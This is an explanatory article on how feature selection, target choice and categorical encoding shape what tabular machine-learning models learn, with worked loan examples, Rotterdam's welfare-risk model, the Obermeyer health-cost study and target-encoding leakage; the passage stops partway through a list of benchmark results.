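# How feature choice and numerical encoding shape what a machine-learning model learns, and why its builders often cannot say what drives its predictions

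## Features, encodings and three meanings of "what drives a prediction"

A predictive model is a mathematical rule that takes a list of numbers describing a case and estimates something not yet known about it, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In machine learning, a computer works out the details of that rule from past cases. Banks use such models to grant credit, welfare agencies to pick claims for review, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and insurers to look for fraud. Most of these models use tables, with one row per person or event and one column per recorded fact. Before the computer starts, people decide which facts get a column and how to represent each fact as a number. Those decisions limit what the model can learn, and they are a large part of why its builders often cannot say afterwards what its predictions are based on.

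### From a file to a row

Ana Ruiz, an invented applicant, asks a lender for 3,000 euros. Her file holds an application form, three payslips, a letter, and a report from a credit bureau (a company that collects people's borrowing records and sells them to lenders). The form gives her age as 34 and her home as a rented flat in the north of the city. The payslips show 2,100 euros a month. The bureau report lists two missed payments in the past year. According to the letter, both fell in the weeks after her former employer went bankrupt without paying its staff.

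The lender's table has columns for age, monthly income, missed payments, housing and district. Each of these is a *feature*, one input to the model. The letter has no column, so nothing in it can affect Ana's score. Age, income and missed payments are already numbers and go in unchanged. Housing and district are words, so the lender needs an *encoding*, a rule that turns a recorded value into the number or numbers the model receives. The lender uses *one-hot encoding* for housing, with one column for each possible value (rents, owns, lives with family). Ana rents, so she gets 1, 0, 0. The lender uses *integer encoding* for district, which gives each category a whole number (north 1, east 2, south 3, west 4). Ana's row now reads 34, 2100, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1.

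The *target* is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. Here it is 1 if a borrower fell 90 days behind within two years and 0 otherwise. Ana's target is blank, but the lender knows the outcome for thousands of earlier borrowers and splits their rows into two sets. It uses the *training data* to set the model's internal numbers. It keeps the *test data* out of training and uses them to check predictions on unfamiliar cases, because a model that had only memorised its training rows would look perfect if it were checked on those same rows.

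### Three ways to turn a row into a score

A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, its *weight*, and adds up the results. Suppose training has produced this rule, with a weight of zero for every feature not shown:

score = −2.0 + 0.6 × missed payments − 0.5 × income in thousands + 0.4 × rents

Ana's score is −2.0 + 1.2 − 1.05 + 0.4 = −1.45. Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, converts a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives her a 19 per cent chance of default. Training finds the weights whose probabilities best fit the known outcomes. One more missed payment adds 0.6 to anyone's score, regardless of the other values in the row.

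A gradient-boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many decision trees and converts the total into a probability. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. The first tree might test whether an applicant has more than one missed payment, then whether her income is below 2,500, and add 0.5 to the score of anyone who, like Ana, meets both conditions. Training then fits a second tree to the errors that remain after the first, a third to the errors that remain after the second, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. Income no longer has a single weight, because it may appear in hundreds of tests with different cut-offs, and its effect on Ana's score depends on her other entries.

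A neural network passes the row through layers of small calculations called units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative results with zero. The outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and the last unit produces the score. Training starts from random weights. It measures the error on a batch of cases, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, and shifts all the weights slightly, repeating these steps many thousands of times. Every unit in the first layer combines Ana's income with her age and district, so the numbers between the inputs and the score have no assigned meaning.

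### What arithmetic a column permits

A linear model with a weight on the district code adds four times as much to its prediction for the west of the city as for the north, though no fact about the city corresponds to that ratio. The standard way to spot this problem comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). It defines measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorts scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing what they record.

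| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that do no harm | Suitable summaries | In a loan file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one swap | counts, most common value | district code |
| Ordinal | order | any change that keeps the order | also median, percentiles | credit grade A, B, C |
| Interval | equal differences | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | also mean, standard deviation | date of application |
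| Ratio | equal ratios, with a true zero | multiplying by a positive constant | also "twice as much" | income, missed payments |

His criterion is that a summary suits a scale if it stays at the same point on the scale after the harmless changes. Suppose a lender codes its grades A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, with C the riskiest. One branch has three customers graded B, B and B, with a mean of 2. Another has A, A and C, with a mean of 1.67, so the first branch looks riskier. Recoding C as 10 keeps the order intact but raises the second branch's mean to 4, so that branch now looks riskier, although the customers are the same. The median grades are B and A under both codings.

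Statisticians have mostly refused to treat the scheme as a set of prohibitions. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, retell a story by Frederic Lord about a professor accused of selling first-year students unusually low football shirt numbers. Shirt numbers are Stevens's own example of a nominal scale, yet a statistician can average them to test the accusation, because it is about the numbers themselves. Percentages, which have a floor and a ceiling, fit none of the four types well. Velleman and Wilkinson's main objection is that statistics the scheme forbids have often given useful results. Stevens had conceded this for means of ordinal data, adding that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

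The objections are good reasons not to use the scales as a rulebook. They are weaker against the underlying check, which is whether renumbering the values in a column would change the answer. Renumbering Ana's district codes would change the answer in a linear model, and how badly that matters depends on the family of model used.

### Three questions in one

Suppose the lender turns Ana down and she asks what drove the prediction. She could be asking which inputs the model's calculation uses, which inputs carry information about default in the lender's data, or what causes people to default. These three questions can have completely different answers.

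An invented case shows how. A lender has records of 1,000 borrowers, of whom 200 had just lost their jobs when they applied. The form does not ask about that. All 200, and nobody else, had an overdrawn bank account and a prepaid phone. Of the 200, half defaulted; of the other 800, 5 per cent did. Job loss was responsible for the difference, and neither the overdraft nor the phone contributed anything. Training has produced this model:

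probability of default = 0.05 + 0.45 × overdrawn + 0 × prepaid phone

The calculation uses only the overdraft, so changing the phone entry in any row leaves the prediction the same. In the data, though, the phone is exactly as informative as the overdraft, since either separates the borrowers who default half the time from those who rarely do. Job loss causes the defaults, but the data has no column for it. The overdraft is a *proxy*, a feature that stands in for something not recorded. If a relative pays off an applicant's overdraft, her predicted risk falls from 50 per cent to 5, but her real risk stays at 50.

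*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) is about the gap between the first two questions. It compares two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among the features. The "interventional" version changes entries in a row while ignoring how features go together in real people. The "observational" version calculates what one would expect the model to predict after learning a feature's value, taking correlations into account. Using US health survey data for 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, since changing it could not change the model's prediction. The observational version gave it some credit because it is correlated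 with features that were in the model.

The same model shows why the third question needs caution. Its predicted risk of death fell as blood pressure and waist size rose. That accurately describes the calculation, but it is not a medical reason to raise either one.

Chen and colleagues hold that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. For a refused borrower they prefer the interventional one, and they tested it on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub by setting up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to the average. Predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features with the interventional version. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, so the test favours that version almost by definition. The test also measured only the model's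 output, not whether the applicants would have become safer borrowers.

In their second case, the goal is to find causes. They took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model whose training penalty pushes many weights to zero. Ranking genes by the observational version recovered more of the 40. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the observational version brings some of the dropped genes back by spreading credit across the group. This helps a laboratory choose what to test next, but it cannot distinguish a gene that affects the response from one that is only correlated with that gene.

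The word "interventional" can confuse readers here because the intervention changes a row of numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists causal reasoning as one use of the interventional version, on the assumption that one can change the features independently. The overdraft example meets that assumption, but the result is still wrong about why people default.

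### Scorecards, checkers and the choice of variables

Lenders were turning applicants into numbers well before they had computers. Kiviat's *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019) dates the first points systems to the 1930s, when the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel and some banks and finance companies began awarding points for occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood. Professionals got more points than labourers, home owners got more than renters, and anyone who scored above a threshold got credit. The designers set the points by judgment, based partly on what they considered signs of good character. Lenders were still giving points for race into the early 1970s; in one system Kiviat cites, a white applicant received 7, a Hispanic applicant 4 and a Black applicant 0.

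Accounts of the statistical version usually start with Durand (1941), who compared good and bad instalment loans from several dozen lenders in *Findings of Risk Factor Studies*. He found that the size of the down payment mattered more than income. Poon (2017) doubts that his work had much influence on later systems, and Kiviat agrees that the industry largely ignored it. In the late 1950s, the firm Fair Isaac offered custom scorecards to 50 lenders, and only one replied.

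Around the same time, Samuel, an IBM engineer, built a checkers program that adjusted its own weights. The program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), scored each board position with a linear model. Samuel wrote 38 features by hand, such as mobility and control of the centre, and the program used 16 at a time, alongside a fixed term for being ahead in pieces. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, then shifted weight towards the features that would have reduced the difference. It eventually moved the feature with the weakest record to the back of a reserve list and replaced it with another.

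Samuel wanted features that did not overlap, but he thought nobody knew enough about checkers to define such a set, so he used many and accepted the redundancy. He could not define some ideas that expert players seemed to use, so the program did not include them. Over a first series of 28 games, the program's play improved from extremely poor to better than average, but the feature with the largest weight changed every few games. At least 20 different features held that position at some point, and two returned to it with their signs reversed. Changes to the procedure made a second series much steadier.

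The psychologist Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the exact weights often hardly matter. He reported predictions of how faculty at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students, based on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings (on only 23 students). A model with fitted weights reached 0.38 on students outside its training data. Putting the three features on a common scale and adding them gave 0.48. Myers and Forgy (1963) had already found a similar result with a finance company's credit applications. Equal weights on all the predictive items were as effective as fitted ones, though one variant of the fitted model separated the worst risks better.

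Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding variables but bad at combining them. His figures show that equal weights are not always better than fitted ones. For 90 Illinois students with ten features each, equal weights predicted slightly better, at 0.60 against 0.57. For 861 psychiatric patients with eleven test scores each, fitted weights were clearly better, at 0.46 against 0.34. Fitting works better when there are many cases per feature, and Dawes put the minimum at 15 or 20. Equal weights also require someone to get the direction of every feature right beforehand.

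The encoding alone can decide a result. Dawes describes a study in which Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Libby then built a linear model of each officer's judgments and found that 77 per cent of the officers did better than their own models. Lewis Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were badly skewed, rescaled them and repeated the comparison with the same firms and judgments. This time 72 per cent of the models did better than the officers they were based on.

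## What is lost when people and events are turned into columns

Goldberg's rescaling worked because the financial ratios still contained the differences between the firms, although the values were badly spaced. If two different situations become the same row of numbers, no rescaling or later algorithm can separate them, so every model must give them the same score.

If two applicants have identical rows, a trained model gives them the same score, whether it is a scorecard, a set of trees or a neural network. A model with a random step could give them different scores, but the difference would come from that step and not from the applicants.

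Suppose that 100 earlier borrowers had rows identical to Ana's. Fifty of them had missed their two payments because an employer stopped paying wages, as Ana's did, and 2 of these defaulted. The other 50 had missed payments for other reasons, and 20 defaulted. With 22 defaults in 100 identical rows, a well-trained model will put the risk at 22 per cent. That is far too high for the first group, which defaulted at a rate of 4 per cent, and too low for the second, which defaulted at 40 per cent. Adding a column for unpaid wages would separate the groups, whereas adding ten thousand more borrowers with the same columns would only make the 22 per cent estimate more precise.

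Merging cases is often harmless. If both groups had defaulted at the same rate, the lender would have lost nothing by giving them one score. Some merging is unavoidable, because a row that recorded everything about Ana would match no earlier borrower, so the lender would still have to decide which differences to ignore. But a lender cannot check the effect of a fact it never recorded.

### The ugly duckling theorem

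Recorded facts, however many, cannot settle which borrowers resemble Ana unless someone chooses which facts matter more. Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, proved this in the 1960s and called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling.

Ana, Ben and Carla are three invented applicants. A *predicate* is anything that is true or false of a person, such as "rents". Two predicates count as one here if they are true of exactly the same people. A predicate can be true or false of each of the three people, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible predicates.

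| True of | Example |
|---|---|
| nobody | is under ten years old |
| Ana only | is 34 |
| Ben only | owns a boat |
| Carla only | plays the cello |
| Ana and Ben | missed a payment |
| Ana and Carla | rents |
| Ben and Carla | applied on a Tuesday |
| all three | wants a loan |

Ana and Ben share exactly two predicates: both missed a payment and both want a loan. Ana and Carla also share two, as do Ben and Carla. All three pairs are equally similar by this count, because it gives applying on a Tuesday the same weight as missing a payment. A lender would consider Ana and Ben the most similar pair.

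Blumson generalizes this in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* With *n* things there are 2^*n* predicates, and any two things share 2^(*n*−2) of them. He measures resemblance by dividing the number of predicates two things share by the number that at least one of them satisfies. Ana and Ben share 2 out of 6, or one third, and the result is the same for every other pair and every finite *n*. By this measure, a cygnet resembles a duckling exactly as much as two ducklings resemble each other.

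The same thing happens if one starts from columns. 37steps, a blog on pattern recognition, describes taking a table of yes-or-no features and adding every feature that logic can build from them. Two original features allow four different rows, and there are 16 ways to assign a yes or a no to each of the four. If all 16 become columns, any two different rows agree on exactly 8, whether they originally differed in one feature or both. With five original features, the number of possible columns exceeds four billion. Adding every combination therefore wipes out the similarities that the original columns contained, rather than producing a neutral description.

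Blumson avoids this conclusion by arguing that resemblance depends on shared properties weighted by how natural or important they are. Leaving out a property gives it a weight of zero, so a lender who records missed payments and ignores the weekday has already chosen some weights. Philosophers disagree about where such weights come from. Nelson Goodman thought they reflected subjective importance, while David Lewis thought some properties were objectively more natural than others. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes a mechanical rule, under which a predicate weighs more if a shorter computer program can generate the set of things it is true of. This rule makes some pairs of things more alike than others, but somebody still has to decide that simplicity should count. Watanabe later proved a broader theorem, in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), that also covers Goodman's "grue"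 puzzle, in which swapping ordinary colour words for artificial ones changes what past observations seem to support.

The theorem applies when every possible predicate counts equally, and no working model counts that way. A lender also has records of who defaulted, and these can show that missed payments, unlike Tuesdays, go with default. Some features are better than others for a given target. A lender therefore need not conclude, as James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny did in a discussion of biodiversity quoted by Blumson, that classifying by overall similarity is hopeless. The theorem does rule out the idea that the facts alone determine who is similar to whom, before anybody has chosen columns or a purpose.

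### Rotterdam's 315 columns

Outsiders rarely get to see how an institution made these choices. One exception is a model that the city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to pick welfare recipients for investigation. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018 and trained a new version every year. The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1, and on average the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some investigations involved only documents. In others, investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes, according to Lighthouse Reports, the journalism organisation that obtained the model.

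Getting the model took nearly two years. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. The reporters approached dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. It also released the trained model but withheld the training data for privacy reasons, sending a chart of each variable instead. The reporters then found real rows, without names or postcodes, in the web file behind the charts, but they never obtained the target values.

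The model had 315 features. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story by Lighthouse and WIRED, 54 of these were caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as of a person's ability to convince and influence others. Other features recorded the length of the person's last relationship, the number of emails to the city, and whether the person played sport. About 20 covered Dutch language skills. None recorded race, ethnicity or place of birth. The model consisted of 500 gradient-boosted trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions, and its training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated.

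One field in the city's files let caseworkers write general observations. Before training, the city turned any comment into a 1 and a blank into a 0. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that the person did show such desire. Adding more decision trees could not have recovered the difference, because the encoding had removed it before training. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes went into the model. Whether a caseworker had written anything could still affect a score. People with weak Dutch were less likely to get comments in fields such as "attitude", and Lighthouse found that these blanks slightly raised the score of an invented migrant worker.

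Another column held a numerical code for the language a person spoke, from a list of 265 languages. About half the records had the code 0. When reporters asked what 0 meant, Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said the city did not know. But people with that code were over-represented among the high scores, so the column separated recipients by something nobody could identify.

Who appears in the table matters as well as which columns it has. People under 27 make up 6.93 per cent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but the actual one contained 52. Age was also by far the most important feature in the city's own evaluation, and younger people got higher scores. The Pulitzer Center story concludes that the model's treatment of the young was based on a sample too small to be of any use. This is slightly overstated,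 because scores fell with age across the range that the reporters tested, and 12,655 of the training cases were 27 or older. But the training data contained very little evidence about people under 27 beyond the trend among older people.

### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse Reports compared the model's scores in two ways. The first compared the scores of groups in the real data, such as men and women. It cannot show why the scores differ, because the men and women also differ in age, language skills and much else. For the second, the reporters made two copies of the whole dataset, set everybody's sex to male in one and to female in the other, and left the remaining columns unchanged. They then ran both copies through the model and counted people as high-risk if their scores reached the cutoff for the top tenth of the training data.

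Many columns depend on one another. For example, a person cannot be childless and have two children. The reporters therefore changed such columns together, following more than 130 rules they found in the code and data. They also repeated the tests on artificial rows with similar statistical patterns and mostly got similar results.

| Trait changed in the copies | Effect |
|---|---|
| Poor instead of strong Dutch, across the language columns | about 2.2 times as likely to be high-risk |
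| Language requirement not met, instead of met 720 days ago | more than 1.5 times as likely |
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times as likely |
| Age, from the lowest-scoring value to the highest-scoring | average score rises from 0.45 to 0.559 |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | more than 5 times as likely |

The two kinds of comparison sometimes produced very different results. In the real rows, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters changed only the number of children, setting it to one in everyone's record, the factor was just 1.09, so most of the gap came from other columns that go along with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The gap between women and men, by contrast, was smaller in the real rows, where other columns partly offset the effect of sex. Women's average score there was 0.01 higher than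 men's, compared with almost 0.02 when only sex was changed.

The WIRED story uses one invented person to show how small changes add up. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam starts at place 16,815 on the list, where places above 27,000 mean a risk of investigation. Changing the person's sex to female adds 4,542 places. Two children add 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. Together, these changes alter eight of the 315 entries and move the person to 28,717. The places are approximate because the reporters did not have everyone's scores, so they simulated 30,000 of them from the average and spread that the city supplied.

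All these tests concern which inputs the model's calculation uses, the first of the three questions that Ana's refusal raised. Without the target values, which the city declined to provide, the reporters could not check whether people with high scores broke the rules more often or compare error rates between groups. Some of the altered rows describe improbable people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The tests cover only the 2020–2021 version of the model, although it shared 70 per cent of its variables with the 2017–2018 version.

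How well the model found violations is less clear than some of the quotations suggest. In internal documents, the city rated it 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". The city found some kind of violation in about 21 per cent of cases in a random sample. If the 50 per cent refers to that rate, the model would have raised it to about 32 per cent, which is a real improvement, but roughly two in three of the people it sent to investigators would have done nothing wrong.

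### The city's reply

Rotterdam accepted the general finding of bias and said that its own tests had also indicated it. The city had changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. It had also come to see the language columns as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands have low literacy too. Recipients must report changes in their household or finances, and the city defended the purpose of the checks by arguing that the longer a change goes unnoticed, the more unpleasant the outcome for the person.

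Work on a replacement has stopped because the city could not rule out that the data contained information related to nationality or origin, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's public entry on the model in the national Algorithm Register. Such information can remain in other columns after the obvious ones are removed. Amsterdam tried a much smaller model, with 15 features.

The register entry, in its machine-translated English version, also states that the algorithm did not process age or health. The city's ranking of the features contradicts this. Alderman Richard Moti set out the ranking in a public letter in August 2021, and *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of it. Age ranks first, with a relative importance of 100. The number of days a person was medically exempt from applying for jobs ranks 13th,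 at 13.82, and psychological obstacles to work rank 28th, at 7.33. The city removed both health columns in 2021 but kept age.

Van Schie and colleagues make a more basic objection to the list, which is that investigators check whether people met the conditions for their payments, yet most of the columns describe people's identity and circumstances. Some columns record legitimate reasons for missing work or appointments, such as illness or caring for a relative. The objection seems right about the list as a whole. Their claim that the amount of benefit is missing is more doubtful, because the Algorithm Register entry includes it among the data used.

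### What a laboratory column records

Rotterdam's comment column showed that a caseworker had written something, but not what they wrote. Similarly, a blood count in a hospital table shows that somebody ordered the test, as well as describing the patient's body. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) found that the ordering and timing of a laboratory test often predicted survival better than its result did.

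Two patients can have the same normal blood count even though one had the test at a routine check-up and the other had it at four in the morning because a doctor was worried. If the table holds only the result, a model must treat them alike. A column for the hour of the order would distinguish them, even though the hour has no effect on anyone's health.

The amount of testing patients receive is itself evidence of how ill they are. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. They compared the quantity of data on each patient with the patient's ASA class, anaesthetists' grading of physical health, in which higher numbers mean sicker patients. Patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders.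 Rusanov and colleagues warned that a study restricted to patients with plenty of data will contain too many sick people. For the same reason, a model could learn something about health from a count of test days, without the test results.

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* points out that doctors often order tests because they already suspect a problem, and that they test more often as disease gets worse. Hospitals rarely take all 39 of the study's laboratory measurements at once, so the researchers trained a separate model to fill in the missing values. The model that made the predictions still had access to some information about which tests the patient had received.

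A column like this can be crude and still predict well. Whether the crudeness is a problem depends on the use. If a hospital wants an early warning, a model whose predictions partly reflect its doctors' suspicions may give them little new information. The model could also do worse in a hospital that orders the same tests routinely, because the presence of a result would not mean the same thing there.

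### Choosing the target

Builders can check a crude feature against the target, but they can't use the training data to check the target itself, because training treats it as the correct answer.

In Rotterdam, the target recorded whether an earlier investigation had found a violation, but did not distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form. The city said that many violations stem from a duty to report small changes immediately, through a process that many recipients do not understand. A person with poor Dutch who misread a form and a person who hid a second income could therefore both count as positive cases.

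The way people were selected for the training data caused a further problem. The city had chosen some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some in checks on a whole category, such as all men in one postcode area. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with 21 per cent in the random sample. Lighthouse gives a hypothetical example. Suppose tips uncover more violations than category checks, and women are more often investigated because of tips. The model will then associate being a woman with violations, even if men and women break the rules equally often. The reporters could not tell whether this had happened, because they did not know how each person had been selected.

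A target can also be accurate and complete but measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used American algorithm that selected patients likely to need complex care for extra help. Its target was the cost of a patient's health care. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains in its account of the study that more complex needs generally mean higher costs, but spending also depends on access to care. Black patients had lower costs because they had less access, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores.

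Suppose two equally ill patients each need $10,000 worth of care. One receives all of it, but the other has trouble getting appointments and receives only $6,000 worth. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the second patient as needing less help. The usual tests would miss this because they compare predictions with recorded costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so checking accuracy separately for each group, a common test for bias, would have found no fault.

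Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They later developed a corrected algorithm. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes that algorithm's predictions as much fairer and more accurate, and repeats a caution from the original study, which covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The general point about targets does not depend on those figures, but the effect might be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

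Other targets besides cost were available. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* labelled 1,024 patients from a health-care claims dataset, half of them Black and half White, by active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs. A hospital could train a model on any of the three using the same feature columns, and the patients at the top of the list might differ depending on which it chose.

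## How the choice of encoding changes what a model can learn

After a lender chooses its columns and target, it still has to encode every entry as a number. The same training procedure can produce good predictions from one encoding and poor ones from another, even when both contain the same facts, because each family of models can fit only certain patterns. A linear model, for example, has one weight per column, so it cannot fit a rate that rises and then falls as the value in a column increases.

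### Three districts

Suppose a town has three districts, Hill, Port and Mill, with equal numbers of past borrowers. The default rate was 10 per cent in Hill, 40 per cent in Port and 10 per cent in Mill. A lender's model uses district as its only feature.

Integer encoding assigns 1 to Hill, 2 to Port and 3 to Mill. A linear model then has to fit a straight line to the three rates. The rates rise by 30 points from Hill to Port and fall by 30 from Port to Mill, so the best-fitting line is flat and the model predicts 20 per cent for everybody. If the lender numbers Port last, the line slopes upwards.

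| Predicted default rate (per cent) | Hill | Mill | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, with Hill 1, Port 2, Mill 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Line, with Hill 1, Mill 2, Port 3 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| One-hot encoding | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| True rate | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The second model rates people in Mill four times as risky as people in Hill, although the two districts have the same record. Logistic regression would give somewhat different figures, but it would also have to put Mill between the other two districts.

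One-hot encoding gives each district its own column and weight. With weights of 10, 40 and 10, the linear model reproduces the true rates, and renumbering the districts doesn't change its predictions. But one-hot encoding needs a column for every category, and each column has fewer cases behind it. It also discards any real order. If credit grades A, B and C get separate columns, the encoding doesn't show that B lies between A and C. The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) recommends integers for such ordered categories, though integers also make the steps between grades equal.

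A tree can recover the true rates from the integer codes. One test (is the code above 1?) splits off Hill, and a second (is it above 2?) separates Port from Mill. Under the other numbering, a single test is enough. The numbering matters more with 300 districts in arbitrary order. A tree needs two tests to isolate one district in the middle of the list, and each test also groups districts that have nothing in common except nearby numbers. In *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning*, Pargent, Pfisterer and colleagues (2021) considered integer codes acceptable only for tree-based models, and were surprised that the codes did poorly even with gradient-boosted trees.

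### Thousands of categories

A column for the applicant's employer might have 10,000 different values, most of them with only a few borrowers each. One-hot encoding would add 10,000 columns.

*Hashed encoding* fixes the number of columns in advance. A formula turns the employer's name into a large whole number, and the remainder after dividing by, say, 100 selects one of 100 columns. A name that produces 52,317 leaves a remainder of 17 and goes into column 17. Employers new to the lender are assigned the same way, so the table never has to grow. However, about 100 employers share each column, so the encoding may no longer distinguish a failing factory from a public hospital.

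*Target encoding* replaces each category with the average outcome of its training cases, so the districts Hill, Port and Mill become 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10. It needs only one column for any number of categories, and it suits a linear model because higher numbers go with higher risk. But it gives Hill and Mill the same number, which does no harm when district is the only feature but can hide a difference when there are others. If renters default often in Hill and rarely in Mill, and owners do the reverse, the two districts can still have the same average, and no model can learn the difference from the encoded column.

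In *Encoding Matters*, Kopp, Maudet and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which every category had the same average target value, so target encoding gave them all the same number and the model could not tell them apart. They found a milder case in real data on mushrooms, where target encoding did no better than assigning integers in random order. Replacing the averages with their ranks, so that no two categories shared a number, did about as well as one-hot encoding.

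Rare categories cause another problem. If an employer has had two borrowers and both defaulted, its average is 100 per cent, which is poor evidence about the third. The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls small categories towards the overall average. A common formula, given for example in *MOCA-HESP* (2025), is

encoded value = (n × category mean + m × overall mean) / (n + m)

where n is the number of cases in the category and m is a number the builder chooses. It works as if the lender had added m imaginary borrowers with the average default rate. With an overall rate of 20 per cent and m = 10, the employer with two defaulters gets (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.33. An employer with 200 borrowers, of whom 40 per cent defaulted, gets (200 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2) / 210 = 0.39, almost its own rate.

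### How target encoding leaks the outcome

Target encoding computes a feature from the target, so it can include a row's own outcome in its features. Suppose the lender target-encodes the customer number, which is different for every borrower. Each category's average is then one person's outcome, 1 for a defaulter and 0 for everyone else. A model can predict the training data perfectly from this column, even though customer numbers have nothing to do with default. New customers have new numbers, for which there is no average. *TILE* (2026), a method for tables that contain text, gives such unseen categories the overall average, so they all get the same value.

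This is *leakage*, which occurs when the training data contain information that would not be available when a real prediction is made. Shrinkage reduces it less than one might expect. With m = 10 and an overall default rate of 20 per cent, a defaulter's customer number gets the value (1 + 2) / 11 = 0.27 and a good borrower's gets 2 / 11 = 0.18. These values are closer together than they would be without shrinkage, but a tree can still separate the training cases perfectly with one cut between them. If it cuts halfway, at about 0.23, it will predict that no new customer will default, because new customers all get the value 0.20, which is below the cut.

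Keeping each row's outcome out of its own encoding is a more reliable remedy. The lender divides the training rows into five parts and encodes each part using averages from the other four. A customer number that occurs once has no cases in the other parts, so it gets roughly the overall average and carries no useful information. For new applicants, the lender uses averages from all the training rows. CatBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, similarly puts the rows in random order and encodes each one using only the rows before it.

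Leave-one-out encoding, which leaves only the row itself out of its average, leaks that row's outcome. Suppose an employer has ten borrowers, of whom four defaulted. For each defaulter, the other nine include three defaults, which gives 0.33. For each good borrower, the other nine include four, which gives 0.44. Within that employer, the lower number identifies the defaulters. *TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) uses the version with separate parts because both simple target encoding and the leave-one-out version have led to overfitting, meaning that a model fits its training cases well and new ones badly.

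A clean test set would expose these mistakes, since the model would do much worse on it than in training. But if the lender encodes the whole table before setting the test rows aside, the customer number will look like an excellent feature in the test too, and will fail only once the model is in use.

Preparing the whole table at once, test rows included, is less dangerous for encodings that ignore the outcome. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and leaky versions of the same procedure on 2,047 datasets with yes-or-no targets. Using test rows to set the scale of the numbers or the boundaries of bins raised the measured AUC by less than 0.005. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

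### Which categorical encoding works best

Researchers have compared these encodings on large collections of datasets. Matteucci, Arzamasov and Böhm (2023), in *A benchmark of categorical encoders for binary classification*, tried 32 configurations on 50 datasets. They used five kinds of model (decision trees, boosted trees, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and support vector machines), four measures of quality and three ways of tuning. Across all of these, four encodings ranked significantly above the rest:

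- One-hot encoding.
- Sum encoding, a variant of one-hot that measures each category against the average.
- Binary encoding, which writes the integer code in base 2 and gives each digit a column. This saves columns, but categories that happen to share a digit also share a weight.
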